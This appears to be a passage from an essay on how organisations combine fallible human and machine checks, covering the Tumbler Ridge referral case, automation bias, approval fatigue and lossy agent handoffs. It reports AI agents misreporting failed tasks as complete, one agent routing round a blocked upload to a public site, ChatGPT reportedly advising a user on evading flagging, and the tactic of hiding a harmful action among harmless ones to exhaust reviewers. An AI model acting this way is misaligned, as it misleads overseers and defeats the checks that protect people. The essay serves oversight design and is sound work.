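The number of stages matters less than the rule that combines them. Economists worked this out for investment decisions. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) asked how an organisation's structure combines the mistakes of individuals, who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. They compared two extremes. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a *polyarchy*, any one unit can approve it alone. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy, but also fewer good ones.

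A warning can take the place of the project. Suppose that four stages consider each warning, that each passes on a genuine one with probability 0.8, and that each wrongly raises a harmless case with probability 0.05. If all four must agree, a genuine warning gets through with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%. If any one of them may raise it, the probability is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%, but the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 18.5%. Rules between these extremes are often better:

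| Rule | Genuine warnings that get through | Harmless cases that raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| All four must agree | 41% | 0.0006% |
| At least three | 82% | 0.05% |
| At least two | 97% | 1.4% |
| Any one is enough | 99.8% | 18.5% |

*Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) studies these intermediate rules, examining how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should require when each further evaluation uses resources. In the example, moving from "at least two" to "any one" catches another 2.6% of genuine warnings but also raises alarms on another 17% of harmless cases. If one case in a hundred is genuine, the change is worthwhile only if a missed warning does more than about 660 times as much harm as a false alarm, which could be true of a mass killing but is unlikely to be true of a mislabelled invoice.

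Most organisations meet this problem when they reuse an approval chain for warnings. Requiring four people to approve the deletion of a database is cautious, because any one of them can prevent it. But if the same four people must all endorse a warning before it reaches the agent, any one of them can suppress it, so the same structure makes the system less safe. A sequence of reviewers who can each close a case also requires them all to agree, even if nobody intended it, because later reviewers never see a case that an earlier one has closed.

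The table also assumes that the stages err independently. If all four read the same summary and always reach the same verdict, every rule gives the same result, an 80% chance of passing a genuine warning and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If their errors are partly dependent, the results fall between these figures and those in the table. An organisation that lets any one stage raise a warning but gives every stage the same material will get less protection than the table shows.

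In *Fallibility in Human Organizations*, Sah (1991) discusses a theorem by Edward Moore and Claude Shannon that enough unreliable components can, in principle, make a reliable system. He points out that complete reliability requires an infinite number of components, which to an economist means an infinite cost. Any real organisation has to limit its number of stages and decide which kind of error it would rather make. False alarms also take up reviewers' time, and long review queues can make every later judgement worse.

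### The decision not to refer the Tumbler Ridge account

OpenAI faced this choice in June 2025, when it reviewed the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, the Tumbler Ridge attacker. Much about the review is in dispute, but the basic sequence is not. An automated system flagged the account, staff reviewed it, and OpenAI banned it without referring it to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reports that the account was flagged for "furtherance of violent activities" and that the company's threshold for a referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees discussed the messages, that some saw them as red flags, and that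 management decided against a referral.

Plaintiffs suing OpenAI say that two employees who reviewed the account recommended contacting the police, as Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports. British Columbia, which is also suing, alleges that OpenAI's leaders declined to do so because the case did not meet a "higher threshold", according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'* (2026).

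A complaint quoted by NPR alleges that Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, or someone under him made the decision and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, ratified it. The complaint alleges this "on information and belief", which means that the plaintiff believes it but has no first-hand knowledge of it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, denies the allegation and says that the investigators and the legal department report to him. Altman has apologised for the failure to alert the police, but his apology doesn't establish who made the decision or why.

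In both sides' versions, the concern reached people with the authority to act on it, and they chose not to refer the account. Kwon's denial includes the phrase "original referral decision". Faster delivery would therefore not have changed the result. Some content may still have been lost on the way, because neither side has made public what the final decision-maker read. That person may have had the full conversations, or only two lines stating that a user had described violent scenarios without naming a date.

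On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the chat logs with narrow redactions, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* reports that they will be unsealed on 8 December. The logs should help outsiders judge how alarming the account looked in June 2025, but they can't show who overruled whom, if anyone did.

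In effect, the review required every stage to agree. The police would have heard about the account only if the automated system flagged it, the reviewers judged it serious and whoever made the final decision agreed. If each of these three stages passed on 80% of the genuine threats it received, about half of all genuine threats would reach the police. The 80% figure is illustrative, because OpenAI has not published its actual rates. Under a rule that let any reviewer make a referral, the account would probably have gone to the police if even one of the dozen employees had felt strongly enough.

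That rule would also have reported many harmless people to the police. With twelve reviewers who each misjudge 5% of harmless accounts, and a referral whenever any one of them wants it, 46% of the harmless accounts under review would be referred. Such mistakes are hard to avoid. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, says in TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* that current technology can't reliably tell a novelist plotting a fictional murder from someone planning a real one. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, warns in the same article that monitoring tools could flag minority groups disproportionately. People in distress may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they fear it will report them. Requiring two reviewers to agree would be a reasonable compromise, and if the plaintiffs are right about the two employees,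 it would have been enough to refer the shooter's account.

OpenAI has mostly changed the standard that reviewers apply. *Our commitment to community safety* describes criteria that allow for a user who never states the target, means and timing of an attack. Looser criteria raise the chance that each stage passes a case on, whether or not the threat is real. Mental health and behavioural experts now also help with difficult cases, bringing knowledge that earlier reviewers may have lacked. Neither the safety page nor O'Leary's letter to the Canadian minister, which also describes these reforms, explains who must agree before a referral or whether a reviewer can appeal.

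Referrals now appear to be frequent. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) relays OpenAI's statement that it made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI gave no breakdown, so readers can't tell whether it is finding more real threats under the new criteria or only making more reports. A useful breakdown would include how many cases reviewers wanted to refer but could not.

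None of these changes helps if the automated system misses an account. After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only when her name became public. Global News cites a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT advised her, while she was using the second account, to present violent scenarios as fiction to avoid being flagged again. If that is accurate, more reviewers would not have helped, because the case never reached them. O'Leary promised better detection of repeat offenders and periodic checks of the automated thresholds, which address this gap more directly than any change to the review.

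The RCMP could have been the stage with its own evidence. The Independent reports that Van Rootselaar had a history of mental health contacts with police. OpenAI's reviewers had no evident way to know this, and the police did not know about the conversations. Information reached the police slowly even after the attack. According to a police filing described in CFJC Today's *Court documents reveal confusion around number of shooters in Tumbler Ridge killings* (2026), investigators heard from the FBI on 15 February, five days after the shootings, that OpenAI had located two accounts. OpenAI has since promised direct points of contact with Canadian police.

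A referral in 2025 might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI's lawyers say that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and the police might have found no grounds to intervene. But a company that can see only the conversations is badly placed to judge whether a threat is credible, so it makes little sense to require near-certainty before it passes the case to someone who can check. The main argument for a high threshold is that a police visit can do harm, especially to a person in crisis. Some of the proposals in TechCentral.ie's article would put an independent body between the company and the police to assess threats while protecting users' anonymity. This extra stage would be worth adding only if the body had access to evidence beyond the company's own summary.

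## Dividing the checks between people and machines

A stage with its own evidence improves a judgement only if someone there examines that evidence. That person increasingly works beside software that has already sorted the cases, proposed an answer or reported the job as finished. A check can then go undone because the person and the software each depend on the other to do it, because people follow the software's answer, because a supervisor loses track of the situation, or because person and machine work from different assumptions about what has happened. A heavy workload can also delay even a careful judgement until it is out of date.

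### When each side leaves the check to the other

People in a group tend to leave a problem to someone else, which psychologists call *diffusion of responsibility*. Teams of AI agents show a similar pattern. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of nine, with a project manager and eight programmers running on the same model. Each had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient under $1,000, but no program could do both. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model and measured the share of cases caught.

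With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, the team's software scored 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the two weakest. The transcripts suggest that teams scored lower because each programmer finished its own module, but the team was less likely than the single agent to run the assembled program on real data, notice the missed patients, or try to fix the fault after noticing it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. On another task, a news recommender, the gaps were only 3 to 17 points and the same behaviours explained them less well.

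Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when their instructions told them to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole system did not close the gap either. The most reliable remedy was to name one programmer as safety lead, with the power to change any file, and to have the project manager write down the safety requirements. No people took part and every agent ran on a Claude model, so applying this to mixed teams of people and AI is an inference. One hypothesis would even suggest the opposite. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) proposes that people paired with an AI system hold themselves more responsible for a bad outcome than people paired with a colleague. However, that hypothesis concerns accepting blame afterwards, which is different from checking beforehand.

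### Following the machine's answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, can lead people to act on wrong advice or overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Complacency* is a closely related decline in monitoring, in which people look less often at the raw data behind a system's answers once it has been right many times.

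In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a sample were tumour cells, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 AI-supported assessments, they switched their answer to match the AI's 67 times. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in the other 38. Those 38 cases are about 7% of all assessments, but a larger share of the assessments in which the AI was wrong. Time pressure did not make the experts switch more often, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

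*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment, from 2023, that found a much larger effect. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The experts in the tumour study had already committed to an answer, which may explain part of the difference.

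People do not always defer to machines. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials. Cadets at the US Military Academy did so less often, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Teaching reviewers only to distrust the machine could therefore make their judgements worse.

How much effort checking takes seems to matter a good deal. The safety report cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong ones when this took extra work. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking study, placed the source documents beside the AI's verdict. About two-thirds of participants opened all of them, and nearly everyone opened at least one for each claim. Putting the original scan or server log on the same screen as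 the machine's answer takes little work and is probably more useful than a reminder to be careful.

### Losing track of the situation

Someone who does a job by hand learns the state of the work while doing it. A programmer who writes a billing function knows which refunds it ignores, but a supervisor who receives the finished function has to work this out. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an *irony of automation*. She argued that the more a system does, the less practice and awareness its operator has when it fails. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply her argument to AI agents and conclude that supervising them weakens the abilities that supervision requires.

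In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested supervision directly by having 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a defect that the automatic checks caught in two others, and contained a silent defect that they missed in the remaining two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

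Participants resolved only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Time spent was a better indicator of success than confidence. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Stronger programmers also did better, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This fits the idea that supervisors need to know the work itself, and that practice at supervising can't replace that knowledge.

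A visible failure may restore attention only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The finding is tentative, because those 11 cases came from only six people and detection across all tasks was about 40% both before and after a visible failure. If it holds up, a reviewer who has just caught an error may soon go back to skimming.

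### Working from different assumptions

*Common ground* is the knowledge partners in a task share about the situation, including what each of them knows, intends and is doing. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) argued in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* that joint work depends on participants being able to predict one another. MITRE, a US research organisation, adds in its guidance on human-machine teams that partners have to keep updating this shared knowledge.

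People give each other many of their updates through small signals. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues describe how partners acknowledge a signal, say how they understood it and show that they are ready for what comes next. A colleague who is stuck usually asks for help or at least looks worried, but an AI agent may do neither.

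*CURA* (2026) examined an agent that operates desktop software and fully solves about four tasks in five. Of its 71 failed runs, 64 ended with a claim that the task was complete, and none with a declaration of failure. If the agent also claims completion whenever it succeeds, the claim should raise a user's estimate that the task is done from 80% to only about 82%. A user who trusts the claim as they would a colleague's would rely on it far too much.

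Developers report similar gaps. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. The most common reason for stepping in, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while 34% mentioned a risky command. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. These users understood what they could see, such as outputs and file changes, but were much less sure what data the agent used or how it reached its decisions. The Central Command staff who expected Maven to catch stale intelligence also misunderstood what it did.

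The agent also lacks information about the reviewer. In the database example, it receives an approval that doesn't show whether the reviewer opened the backup or clicked "allow" without checking it.

### How much attention an approval represents

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes *approval fatigue* as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of requests for permission to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans the agent puts to them.

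The 97% approval rate does not prove that users are inattentive, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if only one in a hundred deserved refusal. The higher rejection rate for plans shows that users do object to some things, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. To measure attention, a researcher has to know which requests people should have refused.

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. Auto mode, an automated check that Anthropic now uses by default in place of most prompts, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the approval rate, though it comes from a company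 testing its own product. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in this test, so the 89% figure alone does not show how well it distinguishes dangerous commands from harmless ones.

In the same data, requiring approval from both auto mode and a person would have blocked few additional dangerous commands. Auto mode missed 116, and the testers refused only 6 of those, so the share blocked would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' misses had been independent of auto mode's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. The testers were therefore, if anything, worse at catching the commands that auto mode missed than the ones it caught.

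Human performance varies widely with the setting. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Those who approved actions individually let through 40% of the requests that overstepped the agent's task. A short session with few prompts is easier to supervise than a long one, and the actions were different too. Designers therefore can't use a single human detection rate in their calculations.

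In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who said they carefully review most or all of an agent's code also said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference that could be chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who did not (70% against 43%), perhaps because heavy users both hear of more incidents and face more prompts. These are self-reports from volunteers, but they give little support to the idea that awareness training alone would fix careless approval.

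User review sometimes fails because the approval request doesn't show what the user is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that did not reveal what the command would do. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. Paying more attention would not have helped a user who saw only the command's name.

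### How workload makes judgements stale

A reviewer who refuses to skim takes longer, and the requests wait. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, applies standard queueing formulas to this problem. Suppose that requests arrive at random, on average λ an hour, and that one reviewer can clear μ an hour, with review times that also vary randomly. The average time from a request's arrival to the decision is then:

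1 / (μ − λ) hours

For a reviewer who can clear 20 an hour, this gives:

| Requests per hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time to a decision | Average number of requests in hand | Decisions that take over an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 80% | 15 minutes | 4 | 2% |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes | 9 | 14% |
| 19 | 95% | 60 minutes | 19 | 37% |

The review itself takes three minutes on average, and the rest is waiting. Requests that arrive at random come in bunches, and a reviewer who is nearly always busy has little spare time to clear one bunch before the next. At 20 requests an hour, the reviewer has no spare time, and the backlog grows without limit.

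Longer waits make more decisions stale. Suppose that the facts behind a request change on average once every ten hours, and that the reviewer works from the material as the agent submitted it. At 16 requests an hour, 2.4% of decisions would rest on outdated facts, compared with 9.1% at 19 an hour. A 19% rise in workload would nearly quadruple the share of stale decisions, even if the reviewer were as careful as before.

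Spare capacity is the most direct remedy. If a second reviewer shares the queue at 19 requests an hour, the average time to a decision drops from an hour to about four minutes. Each reviewer is then idle about half the time, which a manager looking for savings may see as waste. If no more staff are available, *SARC* lists the alternatives as escalating fewer cases, prohibiting the whole class of action, or refusing by default. An organisation can also cap each reviewer's load. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that a cap keeps review substantive, but notes that it does not limit the backlog, so submitters may still wait indefinitely.

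Giving the reviewer an AI assistant may not shorten the queue. *Queue &amp; AI* (2026) shows that assistance can reduce the average human time per task and still increase waiting, because errors that slip through need long corrections later. Suppose that at 16 requests an hour, an assistant cuts 95% of reviews to 1.5 minutes, but the other 5% take 25 minutes. The average review falls from 3 minutes to 2.7, but the average time to a decision rises from 15 minutes to about 18 because everyone behind a long case has to wait for it.

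Reviewers also speed up when the queue grows, which the simple formula leaves out. They give each case less attention, so the backlog stays shorter than the table predicts, and a manager who tracks only waiting times would not notice the problem.

### Deciding who checks what

Srinivasan and colleagues' results suggest that one named party with the power to make changes should be responsible for keeping the data current. For the customer database, the company could make one person in finance responsible for the record of which databases are still in use. Software is better at repetitive work, such as comparing dates and detecting edits to a source, but that person has to decide what the dates mean. A record that someone opened yesterday may have last been checked against the real database three years ago, and a program that looks only at the most recent date would class it as current.

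The power to stop an action can be spread more widely than the power to start one. A needless pause before deleting a database wastes a few hours, while a wrongful deletion may be permanent, so the agent's software, the reviewer and the data owner could each have a veto. This reasoning is weaker where delay also does harm, as in insulin delivery. Auto mode lets the software block an action, but returns to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

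A stop also needs a defined scope, because an agent can look for another route when one fails. Anthropic describes an internal incident in which an agent failed to upload a report to a company drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The automated check blocked that attempt. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. A reviewer may also have no control over agents outside the company. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, note that an organisation loses unilateral control once its agents work in an environment it shares with others. It may be able to stop its own agent but not the supplier's agent that has already received the order.

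Reviewers can judge a case before or after they see the machine's answer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend recording the reviewer's own view first, which should reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. The machine's answer can still sway reviewers afterwards. The experts in the tumour study gave their own estimates first and still abandoned 38 correct ones. But recording the first view makes such changes measurable. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* advises recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI result and the final decision, and counting the changes from correct to incorrect as well as the helpful ones. If reviewers see the machine's answer first, the organisation can't tell whether they agree with it or merely follow it.

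Having reviewers judge a case before they see the machine's answer takes more time, and by the queue calculation, that delay can make other decisions outdated. It therefore suits serious cases that are few. For routine work, reviewers could see the machine's answer from the start, except in a random sample of cases where it stays hidden until they have decided.

The remaining choice is which cases skip human review. Reversible actions within a narrow area, such as editing a file in a test folder, are good candidates. Past approvals are a poor guide because repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a settled preference, as Salerno and colleagues warn. Rules that users write for themselves can also be too loose. In the experiment with the simulated working day, people who first wrote a policy blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action. They also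 approved 67% of the overreaching actions that their policy still referred to them. The experiment can't show why, since each policy determined which requests its author saw.

### When more review makes oversight worse

These findings support a serious objection to the usual demand for more human oversight. Each additional request takes attention from the others, lengthens the queue and gets the reviewer more used to clicking "allow". If people catch 5% of dangerous commands after 50 prompts, asking them to review another 50 harmless commands may do more harm than letting most of those run without human review.

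Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the trade-off between reviewing more actions and overloading the reviewer. An automated guard scored 125 agent actions for risk and sent those above a threshold to a reviewer, who was perfectly reliable up to a set number of reviews and steadily less reliable after that. With a capacity of 50 reviews, sending every action to the reviewer let through 39% of the dangerous ones, while sending only the riskiest 72% let through 22%. With smaller capacities, the best share to send was 64%. An attacker could exploit the reviewer's limited capacity by hiding one harmful action among dozens of harmless ones.

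Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, so the simulation does not show that real reviewers behave this way. A reviewer who tires less, or who takes breaks, might do best by reviewing every action. The result also does not support abolishing human review, since the best settings still referred most actions to a person. That was partly because Turan chose hard cases that the guard scored poorly.

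The better reply to the objection is to make human checks fewer and more independent. A reviewer who sees ten consequential requests a day, with the original evidence and without the machine's verdict, has time to examine them and a chance of noticing what the machine missed. Independence matters as much as having fewer checks, since reviewers who read the same AI summary share its errors. Machine checks can be more independent too. *CURA*'s monitor estimates the risk of failure from the agent's behaviour, without relying on its claim to have finished, and gave a median of 31 steps' warning.

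In selective review, as in OpenAI's account review, reviewers never see the cases that the automated guard misses. Organisations can limit this risk by sending reviewers a small random sample of the cases that would otherwise skip review. Most of these cases will be dull, and reviewers may resent them, but without the sample nobody would find out what the guard was letting through.

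## Writing the record that the next stage acts on

A reviewer with enough time and independent evidence may well reach the right judgement, but the agent that acts on it usually sees only a written record, which has often been rewritten. Two experiments from 2026 measured what is lost in the writing, and they point to different causes. In one, a reviewer reached the right conclusion and a later writer weakened it. In the other, no single writer had seen enough to state the lesson.

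### How a requirement turns into a remark

The experiment in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* used invented office tasks, such as exporting customer data or sharing a document outside the company. In each task, a missing approval or other unmet condition made one of the available actions forbidden. A reviewer model read the full policy record and identified this blocker. Another model call turned the finding into a handoff, such as a summary, a plan or a note. An executor model then chose an action after seeing the handoff and the task's goal, but not the policy record.

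The main comparison covered 1,296 runs across six model configurations. The reviewer had found the blocker in every run, so any failure came later. The researchers counted a blocker as *deactivated* if the handoff no longer made the action depend on resolving it, either because the condition was missing or because it was worded as a caveat. They also counted how often the executor chose the forbidden action.

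| What happened to the reviewer's finding | Blocker deactivated | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| The handoff carried it unchanged | 0% | 0% |
| A summary shortened it but kept its fixed fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| The handoff cited a similar case or exception | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| The handoff fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| The handoff repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
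| The handoff left the approval for the next agent to settle | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Several summaries in a row condensed it | 97.2% | 31.9% |

In one example, a summary meant for a vendor still lacked security approval. The handoff mentioned this but called the approval a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The executor acknowledged that the approval was missing but asked to send the summary anyway. An auditor who checks only that a handoff mentions every open issue would pass this one. A better test is whether each issue still blocks the same action in the handoff as it did in the original finding.

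Chained summaries deactivated the most blockers but led to about half as many forbidden actions as handoffs that left the approval to the next agent, possibly because a deferral can look like permission to the executor, while a vague summary only leaves out the warning. In a separate comparison, a light summary deactivated 25% of blockers but caused no forbidden actions. A company that counted only bad outcomes would have judged those summaries safe, although a less cautious agent might have acted on them differently.

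The design limits how far these figures apply elsewhere. The executor had instructions to trust the handoff, obey explicit blockers and treat caveats as non-binding, and real agents may not have these rules. In the multi-stage chains, one model wrote out the imagined stages and the final note in a single response, so the 97.2% figure does not come from separate agents passing messages to each other. Results varied widely by model. Across all conditions, GPT-5.4-mini lost 22.7% of blockers but never chose a forbidden action, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro in its reasoning mode chose a forbidden action in 58.3% of runs.

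### The four fields of a blocker

The researchers describe a blocker with four fields. The *stop status* marks the action as forbidden for now. The *prerequisite* is what has to happen first, and the *responsible authority* is whoever can settle it. The *fallback* is what the agent may do in the meantime.

To test whether these fields could repair a damaged handoff, the researchers ran each of 64 handoffs through two executor routes. Without repair, the executor recognised the blocker in 6.2% of runs and chose the forbidden action in 85.2%. With all four fields, it recognised the blocker in 99.2% of runs and never chose the forbidden action. The researchers then left out one field at a time. In a related test, they used freshly written handoffs and restored only one field at a time. Without repair, the executor chose the forbidden action in 81.2% of runs in this test.

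| Field | Forbidden actions when it was the only field restored | Forbidden actions when it was the only field left out | Blocker recognised when it was the only field left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop status | 0% | 7.0% | 40.6% |
| Prerequisite | 73.4% | 0% | 90.6% |
| Responsible authority | 21.9% | 0% | 92.2% |
| Fallback | 10.9% | 0% | 91.4% |

The stop label mattered most. The executor can learn from a prerequisite that something is missing, but it needs the label to know whether it may go ahead anyway. This result partly follows from the executor's instructions, which made explicit blockers binding and caveats optional. But in any real system, an agent that reads dozens of remarks also has to decide which ones are binding, and without a label it has to guess from the tone.

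The other fields probably matter more later. If the record has no prerequisite, nobody knows when the stop should end. If it names no authority, the agent may ask the wrong person or decide for itself. If it has no fallback, the agent may sit idle or look for a way around the stop. The experiment ended after one action, so it could not measure these effects. Every task also contained a genuine blocker, so the results don't show how often stop labels would halt harmless work.

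Telling the executor to check for visible authorisation before acting also reduced forbidden actions, from 85.2% to 1.6%. This didn't repair the handoffs, in which 95.3% of blockers were still deactivated. An organisation can reasonably do both, but repairing the record also helps later readers who never received the instruction.

Instructions in everyday use are less specific than the four fields. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the instruction that OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI gives a model for summarising its work for a successor. The summary must include progress and key decisions, remaining steps, critical data, and "important context, constraints, or user preferences". This puts prohibitions in the same category as preferences, and it doesn't require the model to record who may lift a constraint or what to do while it holds.

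### Lessons that no single writer has understood

The four fields help when somebody already knows what the blocker is. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, used real chains of separate agents to study what happens when the writer is still working things out.

Liu built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In one, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. The agent has to discover that two of the lamps display the right dial settings, that one button starts a timed operation and that the other completes it. An attempt, or *life*, earns up to five marks and ends when the agent reaches the goal, runs out of moves or triggers a rule that stops everything. Layouts and starting values change between lives, so a successor benefits from learning the rules but not from copying a route.

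Each world's rules fit in a 300-character note, about two or three sentences. With such a note from the designer, all six models averaged at least 4.6 marks. Liu then compared a single agent that played eight lives and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents. Each one in the chain played one life and wrote a 300-character note for the next, based only on its own life and the note it had inherited.

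| Model | Average marks, chain of notes | Average marks, one agent with memory | Share of learning lost in the chain | Share of loss recovered by writing from the full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra | 4.12 | 4.57 | 19% | 82% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 3.77 | 4.41 | 26% | 70% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 2.40 | 3.07 | 40% | 40% |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 1.94 | 2.52 | 48% | not tested |
| gpt-6-luna | 1.87 | 2.13 | 30% | not tested |
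| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 1.79 | 2.22 | 39% | not tested |

The averages cover the last four lives. The share lost is the gap between the two arrangements, divided by what the agent with memory gained over an agent that knew nothing. For most of the models, a chain of eight agents reached about the same level as a single agent did after four lives.

The last column comes from further experiments that separate the causes, and it covers only the ten worlds where each model lost most. With gpt-6.1-sol, the ordinary chain averaged 1.65 marks on those worlds. Liu then let the writer of each note read the complete record of all earlier lives, but kept the note at 300 characters. The average rose to 3.47. When each new agent received the record itself instead of a note, the average rose to 4.29, about the same as the single agent's 4.24.

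Changing the agent therefore did not lower the score. Compressing the record once lowered the score by 0.82 marks, and writing each note from the previous note lowered it by another 1.82, which is 70% of the total loss. This fits the data-processing inequality, since only a writer with the full record can recover what earlier notes left out.

Liu chose these worlds for their large losses, so results from a wider set are a safer guide. Across all 56 worlds, writing from the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks that gpt-6.1-sol lost, or about 61%. The benefit also depends on which model writes the note. On its ten worlds, gpt-5.6-terra recovered only 40% and lost about as much again by compressing the record once, so a weaker model may still write a poor note even with full access.

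Liu's explanation is that a note contains what its writer has concluded. If a rule takes several lives to discover, each writer sees only a piece of evidence whose importance is not yet clear, and leaves it out. The next writer then has nothing to compare with its own evidence. Similarly, the Monday shift in a security centre might see one odd login and leave it out of a short handover note, and the Wednesday shift might do the same with another. A colleague could notice from both days' logs that both logins came from the same machine, but not from the notes alone.

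A false conclusion also tends to stay once it enters a note. For gpt-6.1-sol, the next note corrected a wrong statement in 16% of cases and repeated it in 60%. Wrong statements were rare, though, at about 6% of facts in late notes. Missing facts were the larger problem, as only half of the facts ever appeared correctly.

Better instructions did not solve this. On the ten worst worlds, asking gpt-6.1-sol for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open gave an average of 1.57 marks, slightly less than the plain request. A template, such as the four fields, can only preserve a judgement that somebody has already reached.

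Longer notes did help, because they had room for observations as well as conclusions. Increasing the limit from 300 to 1,500 characters raised the average from 1.65 to 3.83, slightly above the average for the short note written from the full record. Increasing it to 3,000 brought no further gain. If an organisation can't keep the full record, perhaps because of privacy or secrecy, a moderately longer note is a good substitute.

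The worlds are small and artificial, and Liu does not claim that losses in real work would be the same size. Stronger models lost less overall, but their losses came in the harder worlds that they had only just become able to handle. It would therefore be risky to assume that the next generation of models will eliminate the problem.

### Rules that summaries drop

Coding agents create chains of summaries on their own. When an agent's working memory fills up, its software replaces the history with a summary, a step developers call *compaction*, and a long job may need many such steps. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary dropped about one of the three rules and by the tenth about two were missing,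 even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. The choice of summariser matters here too, since Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.73.

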